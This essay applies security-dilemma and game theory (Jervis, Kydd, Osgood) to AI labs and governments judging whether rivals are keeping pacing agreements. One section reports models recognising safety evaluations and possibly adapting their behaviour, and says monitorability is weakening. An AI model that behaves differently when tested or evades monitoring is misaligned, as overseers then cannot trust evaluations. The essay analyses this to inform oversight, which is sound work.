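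A cheat can exploit the program's tolerance by defecting only occasionally. Au and Nau describe a "hypocrite" that usually plays tit-for-tat but sometimes defects without provocation. The program cannot distinguish these defections from accidents. A hypocrite that defects once every ten rounds and meets no retaliation gains as much as a cheat who uses a fixed allowance of one breach per ten rounds in full.

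Reviewing a longer period could catch cheating that the program misses. At 10 percent noise, an honest cooperator defects by accident in about 10 of every 100 rounds, while a hypocrite that also tries to defect in a tenth of them does so in about 18. A player that punishes 16 or more defections per 100 rounds will wrongly punish the honest rival in about 4 percent of reviews and catch the hypocrite in roughly three quarters. The hypocrite can respond by defecting less often, which makes it harder to detect but also reduces what it gains.

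## The security dilemma: why ambiguous moves are read as hostile

How much an alarm should worry a government depends on how suspicious it already was. Rivals that only want to be safe often start out suspicious, and the precautions they take against each other make the suspicion worse. The political scientist John Herz named this problem in a 1950 article, *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*. Groups with no higher authority to protect them fear attack, so they gather power. Their neighbours then feel less safe and gather power too, and the competition continues because nobody ever feels entirely secure.

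In *History and Human Relations* (1951), the historian Herbert Butterfield described the same trap from the point of view of a government caught in it. The government vividly feels its own fear of a rival but cannot feel the rival's fear of it. It knows it means no harm but forgets that the rival cannot see its intentions. Booth and Wheeler, in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma*, trace the dilemma to an uncertainty present in all human relations.

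Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, compares states with people living under a government. A person can put bars on the windows and avoid dark streets without alarming anyone but criminals. States rarely have such harmless options. Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies.

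### Two models of a threatening rival

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis set out what he called the spiral model. Its reasoning runs as follows:

1. No authority protects states from one another, so each arms for its own safety.
2. Most arms that protect a state can also threaten its neighbours.
3. Each state knows that its own arms are defensive and assumes that its rival knows this too.
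4. If the rival arms in response, the state concludes that the rival must be planning aggression.
5. The state arms further, and the rival, reasoning in the same way, does the same.

Charles Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* treats the security dilemma as the rational foundation of this model. The first two steps describe the dilemma, and the next two add a mistake about what the rival knows.

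Under the deterrence model, the rival really does want to expand. It looks for signs of weakness, and a small concession encourages it to demand a larger one. War breaks out when the rival underestimates the defender's will to fight. A government that accepts this model will hesitate to forgive even a minor breach.

| | Spiral model | Deterrence model |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's aim | Safety | Expansion |
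| Likely response to a threat | Arms further | Backs down if it believes the threat |
| Likely response to a concession | Relaxes and may reciprocate | Demands more |
| Result of forgiving an apparent breach | Tension falls | More breaches follow |

In both the spiral model and the deterrence model, war results from a policy that a government wrongly expects to make its rival comply, according to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. That policy is a threat in the spiral model and a concession in the deterrence model. Neither model fits every rival, so a government needs evidence about the rival it faces.

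If a rival arms after being threatened, that is little evidence of whether it is frightened or expansionist, because supporters of deterrence can reply that the threat was too weak. Its behaviour when nobody is threatening it is better evidence. A frightened state should slow down when the other side does, accept limits that bind both sides and choose protection that threatens nobody, if such protection exists. An expansionist state should keep building through the lull and answer concessions with new demands. In the 1976 book, Jervis advised people debating policy to ask what behaviour by the adversary would count as evidence for their view. Otherwise they can fit almost any move to the model they already prefer.

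Governments also look for weapons that exceed any defensive need as a sign of aggression. In January 1939 Mussolini told Neville Chamberlain that Hitler was arming for defence. Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for any combination of powers to attack successfully, and asked why it needed more arms. He was right to be suspicious, but the same test can mislead. At the 1930 London naval conference, Japan wanted 70 percent of the American strength in heavy cruisers, and the United States insisted on 60. A Japanese spokesman said the difference would allow the Americans to attack. Jervis warns that such inferences are especially likely to be wrong because states underestimate how much they threaten others.

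The opposite mistake, reading hostile moves as defensive, can be worse. Many British leaders believed that needless hostility had helped cause the First World War, so they were inclined to see Hitler as a man with limited grievances. Appeasement would have suited a Germany that wanted only security, but Hitler wanted to expand.

### Offence, defence and compute

In his 1978 article, Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether others can tell a defensive posture from an offensive one.

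When defence has the advantage, arms races tend to die out. A state can offset each dollar its rival spends on attacking forces with less than a dollar of its own, so each reply is smaller than the one before. If offsetting a dollar takes more than a dollar, the replies grow, as they do when AI labs keep exceeding each other's compute. When attack has the advantage, a state also has less time to judge what its rival is doing, because a state that could lose a war in weeks cannot wait for clear evidence that its rival is arming.

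| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Postures look the same** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states must act like aggressors | A security dilemma, but both sides can be reasonably safe |
| **Postures look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible and gives warning | Doubly stable |

Jervis thinks that Europe before 1914 came close to the doubly dangerous case, and that most of history resembles the case where defense has the advantage but offensive and defensive postures look alike. Leaders' beliefs about military technology shaped the 1914 crisis more than the technology itself. They expected whoever attacked first to win quickly, but trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argues that leaders who understood this would have found themselves in the doubly stable case.

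AI compute belongs in the upper row. The same chips can search software for flaws to repair or for flaws to exploit. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military uses of AI are deeply integrated and often functionally identical. Nuclear technology, by contrast, has a narrow range of uses and visible infrastructure.

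Which column fits is harder to settle. James Fearon argues in the same collection that AGI will not make it possible to reliably disarm a well-prepared nuclear power or defend perfectly against one. Since Jervis treats secure nuclear retaliation as equivalent to an advantage for defence, this would put the nuclear powers in the right-hand column. But Miles Brundage warns that a state may feel compelled to strike first if it believes a rival is about to neutralise its deterrent, and Karl Mueller stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe, even if they are wrong. A government convinced that the first country to reach AGI will dominate the others will behave as if it were in the left-hand column. Labs have no equivalent of nuclear retaliation if a competitor pulls ahead.

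Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI systems recognisable, for example through watermarks or distinct hardware. This might calm fears about weapons, but it would not help a lab find out whether a competitor's civilian data centre is training a larger model.

Jervis also considers how much a state loses if its rival exploits its restraint. Opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb thought the United States could safely let the Soviet Union take a temporary lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly mean catastrophe. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what an ambiguous move means, and waiting gives its rival less reason to arm.

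### How two peaceful states can frighten each other

The political scientist Andrew Kydd showed in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997) that perfectly rational states can spiral without the mistake the model seems to need, in which each state forgets that its rival cannot know its intentions. An aggressive state is more likely to build weapons than a peaceful one, so a build-up should raise others' suspicions even if they know that peaceful states sometimes build out of fear.

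Suppose states A and B both want only safety. Each gets 3 if both hold back, 2 if it arms alone, 1 if both arm, and −3 if it alone holds back. This is a stag hunt, and by the formula given earlier, a state should hold back if it is at least 80 percent confident that the other will.

State A sees a 10 percent chance that state B is aggressive and will arm regardless, and a 5 percent chance that B is peaceful but will arm out of fear, perhaps because of a faulty intelligence report. A is therefore 85 percent confident that B won't arm, so it holds back. But B is peaceful and has received such a report, so it arms. A should now put the chance that B is aggressive at 10 in 15, or 67 percent, so it arms too. B learns nothing about A's intentions from this response, because A would have armed whether it was peaceful or aggressive. B's original fear remains, even though neither state has reasoned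 badly.

If A had known about the faulty report, it would have expected B to arm whatever B's aims were, and would have learned nothing about those aims from the build-up. Kydd's model therefore includes uncertainty about what a rival fears as well as what it wants. Suspicion can also spiral downwards in the model, because a trusting state that chooses not to arm reveals that it is not aggressive.

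A misread move can have the same effect. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's repeated model, two states take turns moving first, and a state sometimes mistakes restraint for arming but never the reverse. Suppose the payoffs are those above, each state initially sees a 10 percent chance that the other is aggressive, and the error rate is 5 percent. If A holds back and B mistakes this for arming, B's suspicion jumps to 69 percent and B arms. A cannot see B's mistake, so it must consider that B may be aggressive, B may have misread A, or A may be misreading B. A's suspicion rises to 53 percent, well above the 30 percent or so at which a first mover should abandon restraint. Both states arm from then on. Each now expects even a peaceful rival to arm, so the rival's moves give it no reason to revise its suspicion.

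The outcome is different if A can see that B misread its move. A then understands why B is arming and keeps showing restraint until B reads a move correctly. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that two peaceful states in this position eventually settle into peace with probability one. They assume, however, that states care only about the current round. A more patient state might accept a loss now to find out whether its rival is peaceful, even when misreadings are private.

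Kydd concluded that tragic spirals, in which both states want only security, should be a small share of conflicts, especially as information improves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky dispute this for long rivalries. In one version of their model, each state remembers only the last move it saw. After a long conflict, it realises that a single old error could have caused the fighting, so it tries restraint again. With the numbers above, the states do this every six rounds, and at least one of them arms in about 16 percent of rounds. If the error rate falls from 5 to 1 percent, that share falls only to 12 percent. When errors are rare, an apparent breach looks more like real aggression and does more damage to trust, so the states wait 26 rounds before trying restraint again.

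### Why each side excuses itself

Psychology adds to these rational fears. People tend to blame their own hostile acts on circumstances and a rival's on the rival's character. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memo on whether to build a railway towards the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author wrote that a British line would bring a "defensive advantage", and a Russian line to the same place an "offensive advantage". The author considered what would happen if Britain, Russia or both built a line, but never mentioned the possibility that neither would.

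A government that thinks its own arms are harmless will treat another country's objection to them as evidence that the country has hostile plans. During the Senate hearings on the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation claiming the treaty was directed against it should remember the Biblical line about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them.

A lab that believes its own moves threaten no one can badly misread a rival's response. Suppose lab B expands its compute, lab A then does the same, and B had previously thought there was a 30 percent chance that A meant to break their agreement. If a frightened but honest lab would respond this way 80 percent of the time and a cheating one 90 percent, B's suspicion should rise only to 33 percent. But if B is sure that its own expansion gave A nothing to fear, it may think that an honest lab would respond this way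 only 10 percent of the time. B then applies Bayes' rule correctly, but its suspicion rises to 79 percent because it is wrong about how threatening its expansion looked.

Good behaviour is slow to correct the error. Jervis argued in the 1976 book that governments tend to credit their own influence when a rival does what they want and blame the rival's nature when it does not. If a rival slows down, the government concludes that pressure works and may apply more of it to a state that had been trying to reassure it.

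Both sides can make these excuses about the same events. Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe a 2022 security conference where the American defence secretary said that American policy on Taiwan had not changed but China's apparently had. The Chinese defence minister said there that Taiwanese separatists and outside forces were trying to change the status quo. Analysts in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* (2026) warned that distrust between the two countries is making the AI race more dangerous.

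Rivals also hear statements meant for others. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite research finding that Croatian villages that could pick up Serbian radio, which was meant for Serbs, voted more for extreme Croatian nationalist parties than villages that couldn't. Politicians who promise voters they will win the AI race, or chief executives who promise investors the same, may likewise frighten foreign audiences.

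### The missile gap

The American fear of a "missile gap" in the late 1950s shows how a misreading can lead to weapons that outlast it. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, American intelligence projected that the Soviets could have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. Satellite photographs soon showed far fewer missiles than expected, and by September 1961 the official estimate was between 10 and 25 launchers, though the real number seems to have been about four.

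Analysts could not see what Soviet factories were building, so they had based their estimates on what the factories could build. The US Air Force, which stood to gain the most from a larger missile force, produced some of the highest estimates. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the false alarm by boasting that his country was turning out missiles like sausages, and he used the supposed lead to press his demands over Berlin. The case has elements of both models. Khrushchev was trying to gain from a threat, as the deterrence model predicts, but the Soviet missile force was much less dangerous than Americans feared.

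Even after correcting its estimate, the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union began a large build-up of its own. In a 1967 speech, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. He explained that planners had prepared for the worst plausible case, and that the Soviet build-up was partly a reaction to the American one. The overestimate of Soviet forces had thus helped to cause a real Soviet build-up within a decade.

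### Reassurance in small steps

If fear drives the spiral, one side may be able to reverse it by showing that it is not a threat. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a method he called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction. A state announces a small concession in advance, invites its rival to respond in kind, and makes the concession on schedule whether or not the rival has agreed. It continues making small concessions for a while even if the rival does not respond. If the rival reciprocates, the next concessions can be larger. Throughout, the state keeps enough weapons to defend itself, and it resists if the rival tries to take advantage.

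The standard payoffs show when such an initiative is worth trying. Suppose A and B are stuck in mutual defection, earning 1 point each per round, and A cooperates for two rounds. If B plays tit-for-tat, A gets 0 in the first round and 3 in every later one. If B always defects, A gets 0 twice and then returns to defecting. At δ = 0.9, the attempt is worthwhile if A sees at least a 10 percent chance that B will respond. At δ = 0.5, the chance has to be 60 percent, so A needs much more confidence in B when the race may end soon. Smaller steps require less confidence. If A lost 10 points a round by cooperating alone, instead of 1, it would need a 70 percent chance of a response even at δ = 0.9.

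Kennedy's policy in 1963 roughly followed Osgood's method. In June he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The Soviet press printed his speech, the Soviet government stopped jamming some Western broadcasts, and in August the two countries and Britain signed a treaty banning all but underground tests. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni presented these events as a successful trial of the method. But the Cuban missile crisis months earlier had already given both governments a strong reason to reduce the danger, so the events cannot be credited to Osgood's method alone.

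### What makes a concession convincing

A concession reassures a rival only if an aggressor would not also make it. It must be a costly signal, meaning an act that a player planning to cheat would lose too much by imitating. Kydd points out that a concession with no military importance is cheap talk, while one with too much is too dangerous for a peaceful state to make. A useful concession falls between these extremes.

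Suppose a lab is considering whether to give up a project to show that it is honest. It would gain 5 points from being trusted, whatever its plans. An honest lab would lose 3 points by abandoning the project, but a lab planning a secret training run would lose 8, because the secret run depends on the project. Only the honest lab would make this concession, so a rival that sees it can infer that the lab is honest. If the concession were half as large, the losses would be 1.5 and 4 points, and both kinds of lab would make it. If it were twice as large, the losses would be 6 and 16, and neither would.

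Kydd found that weak states, and states that would suffer most from arms races and war, are the most likely to signal peaceful intentions by not building arms. In *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested his theory of reassurance on human participants and found strong support for the direction of its predicted effects. But laboratory players do not risk their survival, so the result is better evidence about whether people understand such signals than about whether governments would dare to send them.

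### Reassurance from a country with a large lead

Reassuring other countries is harder for a state on its way to overwhelming power. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They worry that a rival might start a war to stop the United States from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lasting ability to get its way by any means of power. They doubt that AI will make such an advantage possible, but they think fear of it could still be dangerous.

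They sort costly signals by when the state pays and whether its later behaviour changes the bill.

| Type of cost | When the state pays | Example | When it restrains an aggressive state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, if it breaks its word | Loss of reputation after a public pledge | If the penalty is at least as large as the gain from dominance |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Money spent on mobilising troops | Never |
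| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Upkeep of a base abroad | Never |
| Reducible cost | Now, with a refund if it keeps its word | Assets that a third party holds | If the deposit is at least as large as the gain from dominance |

Suppose using the advantage would be worth 100 to an aggressive United States and nothing to a restrained one, and each side would lose 20 in a war to prevent it. A restrained government would accept up to 20 in sunk costs to avoid the war. An aggressive one would accept up to 120, because avoiding the war also lets it gain the 100 later. An aggressive government will therefore accept any sunk cost that a restrained one would. Kydd's signals work because they require an aggressor to give up something it needs, whereas an aggressor that accepts a sunk cost can still wait and attack when it is stronger.

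A penalty or deposit of 100 removes the aggressive government's reason to use its advantage, although it does not reveal whether a government is aggressive. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep a large number of AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its word, that country could seize or destroy the chips.

Two obstacles remain. The first, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem, is that AI may make a state so strong or rich that today's penalties no longer matter. If the advantage turns out to be worth 1,000 instead of 100, a deposit of 100 is far too small. A state that no longer depends on others may also care little about its reputation, and domestic voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary.

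The type shift problem is that a state's intentions can also change. An election can bring in a more aggressive government, and leaders can change once they hold power. In the model, a rival will refrain from war only if the chance of such a change is at most the harm from war divided by the harm from being at the other state's mercy. If these harms are 20 and 200, the rival will tolerate at most a 10 percent chance that a restrained government turns aggressive.

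That figure applies if the rival is certain that the United States will gain the advantage. If it sees only a 15 percent chance of that, it can tolerate a 67 percent chance that the government turns aggressive. Patell and Guest therefore think that demonstrating restraint is much easier while rivals are unsure what AI will make possible. They expect no single measure to be enough and suggest combining several, including sustained diplomacy, more congressional control over first strikes and instructions that make AI systems respect other countries' sovereignty. A lab that makes unilateral commitments faces the same two problems, since success can leave it with less to lose by breaking its promises and can change who runs it.

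### Objections to reassurance

Offensive realists, led by John Mearsheimer, doubt that reassurance can do much. They argue that states can never be certain of one another's intentions, so each state, putting survival first, has to assume the worst and seek as much power as it can. A rival that is sincere today may have a different government in ten years.

The premise is true, but restraint does not always require certainty. In the example of the two frightened states, 80 percent confidence was enough. As in any stag hunt, the required confidence rises with the loss from holding back alone. If the payoff for holding back alone falls from −3 to −99, the required confidence rises to 99 percent. Offensive realism is therefore most persuasive when one betrayal could destroy the victim, and much less persuasive when a state can absorb a loss and respond. People who believe that the winner of the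 AI race will permanently dominate everyone else are close to the realist position, whatever they think of their rivals' character.

The economists Michelle Garfinkel and Stergios Skaperdas raised a different objection in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information* (2000). In their model, rivals may fight even though each knows everything about the other. Peace requires both sides to keep paying for arms so that neither can dictate terms, while a war can give the winner a lasting advantage and spare it that expense.

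Suppose two rivals split a prize of 10 equally every round and each has to spend 3 on arms, leaving each with 2. A war would destroy 4 points of the prize in the round they fight. Each has an even chance of winning, and the winner takes the whole prize from then on without needing arms. Fighting gives each side an expected payoff of 0 in the first round and 5 in every later one, so it is better than armed peace whenever the discount factor δ is above 0.4. Patience, which sustains cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, makes war more attractive here. Patell and Guest cite a related result by Robert Powell (2006), in which an expected shift in power causes bargaining to break down even though both sides are fully informed.

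Better information about intentions cannot prevent such a war, because neither side has misread the other. Reducing the arms spending that peace requires can prevent it. If the rivals could safely cut that spending from 3 to 1, war would be worthwhile only for δ above two thirds, and if they needed no arms at all, war would never be worthwhile. But each would have to be sure that the other had made the same cuts.

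## What chip purchases, safety claims and model releases reveal

A lab or government that wants to know whether a rival is holding back can watch the chips it buys, the claims it makes about safety and the models it releases, but honest rivals and cheats both do all three.

### Chip purchases

Lab A's order for a hundred thousand chips could be for serving more customers or for a secret training run, because the same chips can be used to train a new model and to run a finished one for users (inference).

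A buyer may also stockpile chips it does not yet need. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and a company that fears losing its supplier has good reason to buy early. The AI Frontiers commentary *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives a hypothetical example in which American officials see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a nationwide cloud computing service.

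Visible chip purchases tend to cause false alarms, but export controls can also cause the opposite error, a missed violation, because they give buyers a reason to hide chips. Smuggled chips do not appear in official sales figures, so a rival that relies on those figures will underestimate how many the buyer has. Investigators who uncover the smuggling learn that the buyer evaded the controls, but not why it wanted the chips.

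A rival can tell the two explanations apart only if it knows how the lab is using its chips. Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that labs publish how they divide their compute among serving customers, research that improves capabilities, other research, safeguards and idle machines. Stockpiled chips would be reported as idle. In their illustration, a lab that is not pacing uses 66 percent of its compute for capabilities research, while one that is pacing uses 20 percent for that research and 51 percent for serving customers.

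Suppose a lab doubles its chips while switching from the first division to the second. Its compute for capabilities falls from 66 units to 40, but its rival sees only a large purchase. A lab that switches from the second division to the first more than triples its compute for capabilities without buying any chips.

Serving customers and improving models overlap, however. Dean and Larsen keep a separate count of the customer traffic that a lab later uses for training. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) explains that a model often performs better if it can use more compute while working on a task. Some newer models keep improving even when they use far more compute on a task than they ever did in training. A lab can therefore get more capability out of chips that only do inference.

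Any rule for sorting these activities will misclassify some of them. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than miss real capabilities work, because a lab could exploit a definition that is too narrow. If both labs apply the broad definition to complete records, it only makes the limit stricter. But a lab that applies it to a partial view of a rival's work will raise more false alarms.

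### How much compute a leading model needs

Chip counts became weaker evidence in December 2026, when Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, described its models' training compute in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He wrote that algorithmic progress had driven most of the recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high.

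A rough calculation shows what this means for lab A's order. Suppose a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and does useful work 40 percent of the time. A hundred thousand of these chips would complete 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days, and ten thousand would take about 290. Under a year-long agreement, a lab that already owned ten thousand chips could finish a secret run of that size without buying any more.

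If a secret run needs few new chips, a large order is less likely to mean that a lab is planning one, and the absence of an order is less reassuring. Suppose lab B thinks there is a 10 percent chance that lab A is planning a secret run, and suppose an honest but growing lab would place a large order 40 percent of the time.

| B's belief about a secret run | Chance that a cheat places the order | Suspicion after an order | Suspicion after no order |
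|---|---|---|---|
| It almost always needs new chips | 90% | 20% | 2% |
| Existing chips are often enough | 60% | 14% | 7% |

The last column shows most of the loss. Buying no new chips removed nearly all suspicion of a rival when secret runs almost always needed them, but it removes less than a third once existing chips are often enough.

Overestimates also matter if the agreement sets a ceiling on training compute. If outsiders' estimates are typically twice the true figure, a lab that used 6 × 10²⁵ operations will appear to have broken a ceiling of 10²⁶.

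A chip count also misses better training data, which accounts for part of the algorithmic progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the published methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs 3.7 times. If the two gains multiply, training on the same chips was about 44 times as efficient in 2025 as in 2019. But the experiments used at most 10¹⁹ operations, one ten-millionth of 10²⁶, so the gains at the frontier may be quite different.

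*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, called Kaplan's figures "really bad news" for most proposed international agreements that rely on verifying compute. LessWrong user Vladimir Nesov replied that Kaplan's statement covers most of the year's models, not all, so the strongest may have used more compute. Rivals also have only Anthropic's word for the figures.

Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Anthropic described it in September as "among the most verifiable inputs", as Wheatley (2026) reported in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. These statements can both be true even if the final training run is cheap, because researchers also need compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

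*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates how much those experiments matter, using a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45 and AI's work counts as labour. In this model, doubling research compute alone speeds up progress by 37 percent. The evaluation group METR had attributed 80 percent of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI, and Tadepalli argues that the growth in research compute brings that share below half. A rival's total stock of chips therefore still helps in estimating how fast its research could go, though it is poor evidence of whether the rival has started one forbidden run.

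### Safety claims

A lab may claim that tests found little risk of dangerous behaviour in its model, or that it delayed a training run. A rival may believe the claim or suspect the lab of hiding something. If the lab is sincere but wrong, a rival that accuses it of lying makes the same kind of mistake as one that misreads a chip order.

Outsiders can test public models themselves, but these tests are becoming less conclusive. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research are getting harder to measure. Checking what happens inside a lab requires the lab's permission. METR got extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of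 the evidence METR had found most informative.

Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. A lab protecting trade secrets and a lab hiding a problem would both redact a great deal, so the redactions alone are weak evidence of either motive. METR could at least disclose where the redactions affected its findings. Even full access would have left some doubt, because METR found several plausible interpretations of much of the redacted evidence, and Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain.

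Claims about restraint can be even harder to check. In November 2026 Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. A rival cannot reciprocate a delay it does not know about. If it hears of the delay only afterwards, and only from the lab that wants the credit, it may suspect that a technical problem caused it. Osgood's method of announcing a concession in advance makes this explanation less plausible, since a lab can't easily predict a technical problem. Rivals would still need access to confirm that training had stopped.

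### When a model recognises a test

Safety tests are less informative when a model can tell it is being tested, because it may give the answers evaluators expect instead of behaving as it would in real use. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI has found its newer models can often tell when they are in a test.

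Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model is unsafe. A test exposes an unsafe model 80 percent of the time if the model does not suspect a test, but only 10 percent of the time if it does. Safe models always pass. If models never suspect a test, a pass lowers the observer's estimate from 20 to 5 percent. If they suspect one 96 percent of the time, a pass lowers it only to 18 percent.

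The 96 percent figure measures how often the model raised the possibility of a test, not how often it changed its behaviour as a result. The example assumes a large change in behaviour, and the test would be more useful if the change were smaller. A failure is still strong evidence, because there is little reason to expect a model that misbehaves even when it suspects a test to behave better in real use.

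A test is more likely to miss violations when the model recognises that it is being tested. This also hurts honest labs, because if rivals know that a clean result means little, a lab with a safe model cannot use one to reassure them, and a tense rival may see its claims as propaganda.

Records of how the model behaves in real use would be better evidence. OpenAI monitors its models during training and internal use, and uses AI agents to search for misbehaviour. Developers often have a second AI system review an agent's actions and written reasoning. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that, in UK AISI's tests of frontier models, many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. Evaluators can make their tests more realistic, since inconsistent data or tool responses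 can show a model that it is being tested. Tillman also warns that a model's most dangerous abilities may appear only when it can use far more compute than it had in training.

### Model releases

A model release is more reliable evidence than a chip count because it proves that the model exists and lets outsiders test it. But releases come late, so a lab that releases a model after agreeing to slow down may be racing, or may have trained the model before the agreement. The absence of a release is also ambiguous, because the lab may be holding back or may be using a stronger model internally.

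If a model takes three months to train and two to test, a lab that releases it in mid-November started training it in mid-June. A rival that retaliates in November is responding to a decision made five months earlier, and it won't see what the lab has decided since then until later releases.

The delay also makes cheating harder to deter. Suppose B uses the grim trigger but learns of breaches only from releases, so A can defect for d rounds before B responds. With the standard payoffs, the threat of permanent retaliation deters A only if δᵈ is at least one half. B therefore has to find out within six rounds at δ = 0.9, and within three at δ = 0.8.

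A lack of model releases is the more dangerous signal to rely on. Suppose two labs agree to slow down and neither releases anything for six months. Each can believe that the other is complying while both keep improving their internal models. To check, each would need to know what the other's unreleased models can do.

### Anthropic's releases after its call for pacing

Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, about two months after its chief executive called for a slowdown. Whether this was a breach depends on what Anthropic had promised.

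| Possible promise | Did the November releases break it? | What else a rival would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| No new models for several months | Yes | Nothing |
| No larger training runs | Unclear | How much compute the models took and when training began |
| Slower growth in capabilities | Unclear | The trend over several models, including unreleased ones |
| A slowdown if other labs join | Only if the others had joined and Anthropic had not slowed | What the other labs had agreed to and done |

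The last row is closest to what Anthropic published. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that "we must slow the pace" of capability improvements and that progress "will still seem fast". Wheatley described the plan as an industry-wide, coordinated slowdown. Anthropic wrote in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its figures to change if labs coordinated on pacing, which implies that it had not yet made the full change alone. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that Anthropic did grant this access in September, and releasing a model does not break that promise.

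The November releases alone were not a defection under these texts. A competitor could still have taken "we must slow" as a promise by Anthropic to slow down first, and the releases as proof of hypocrisy. The September essay also warned that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" to the world, so Chinese officials could read the call for pacing as an attempt to preserve an American lead. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) listed the voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken, so rivals received evidence of progress and claims of restraint at almost the same time.

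A lab's promise to slow its progress would be especially hard to check. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that the best score on its capabilities index had grown almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. It dated the change to April 2024, roughly when labs turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete showed a 40 percent acceleration in October 2024. The two measures differ by six months on when progress sped up and by a factor of two on how much, so a rival can't tell from one or two releases whether a lab has slowed down.

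### Copied outputs and cheap training

States have the same trouble reading each other. On 8 September 2026, three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, formally accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy the outputs of American models. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the firms included DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, and that the agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. China called the accusation "groundless".

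Distillation trains one model on the answers of another. A Chinese model may resemble an American one because of an organised campaign to collect answers, or because it was trained on text from the web, where the output of American models is common. Account records could help to separate these explanations, for example by showing whether linked accounts had sent large numbers of systematic questions. They would be less useful for showing what the Chinese government knew. Even if it knew about a campaign, it may not have directed it, and a government that retaliates against China for what a company did may be punishing the wrong player.

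It is also unclear which shared limit the copying would break. American labs forbid it in their terms of service, but only one side wrote those rules. The two governments kept talking after the accusation. Twelve days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the United States had proposed a system for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that agreed contacts and procedures could help clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis. Lim and Kok point out that such channels have failed before. In 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

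An earlier dispute concerned how much DeepSeek had spent. In January 2025 the company released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download and test. R1 scored 139 on Epoch AI's index, between the September 2024 preview of OpenAI's o1 (135) and the full version released that December (142). Outsiders could easily check R1's abilities, but not its cost. DeepSeek had said that the final training run of V3, the model on which it built R1, cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Alexandr Wang, then head of the American company Scale AI, said he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 advanced chips that it could not discuss because of export controls.

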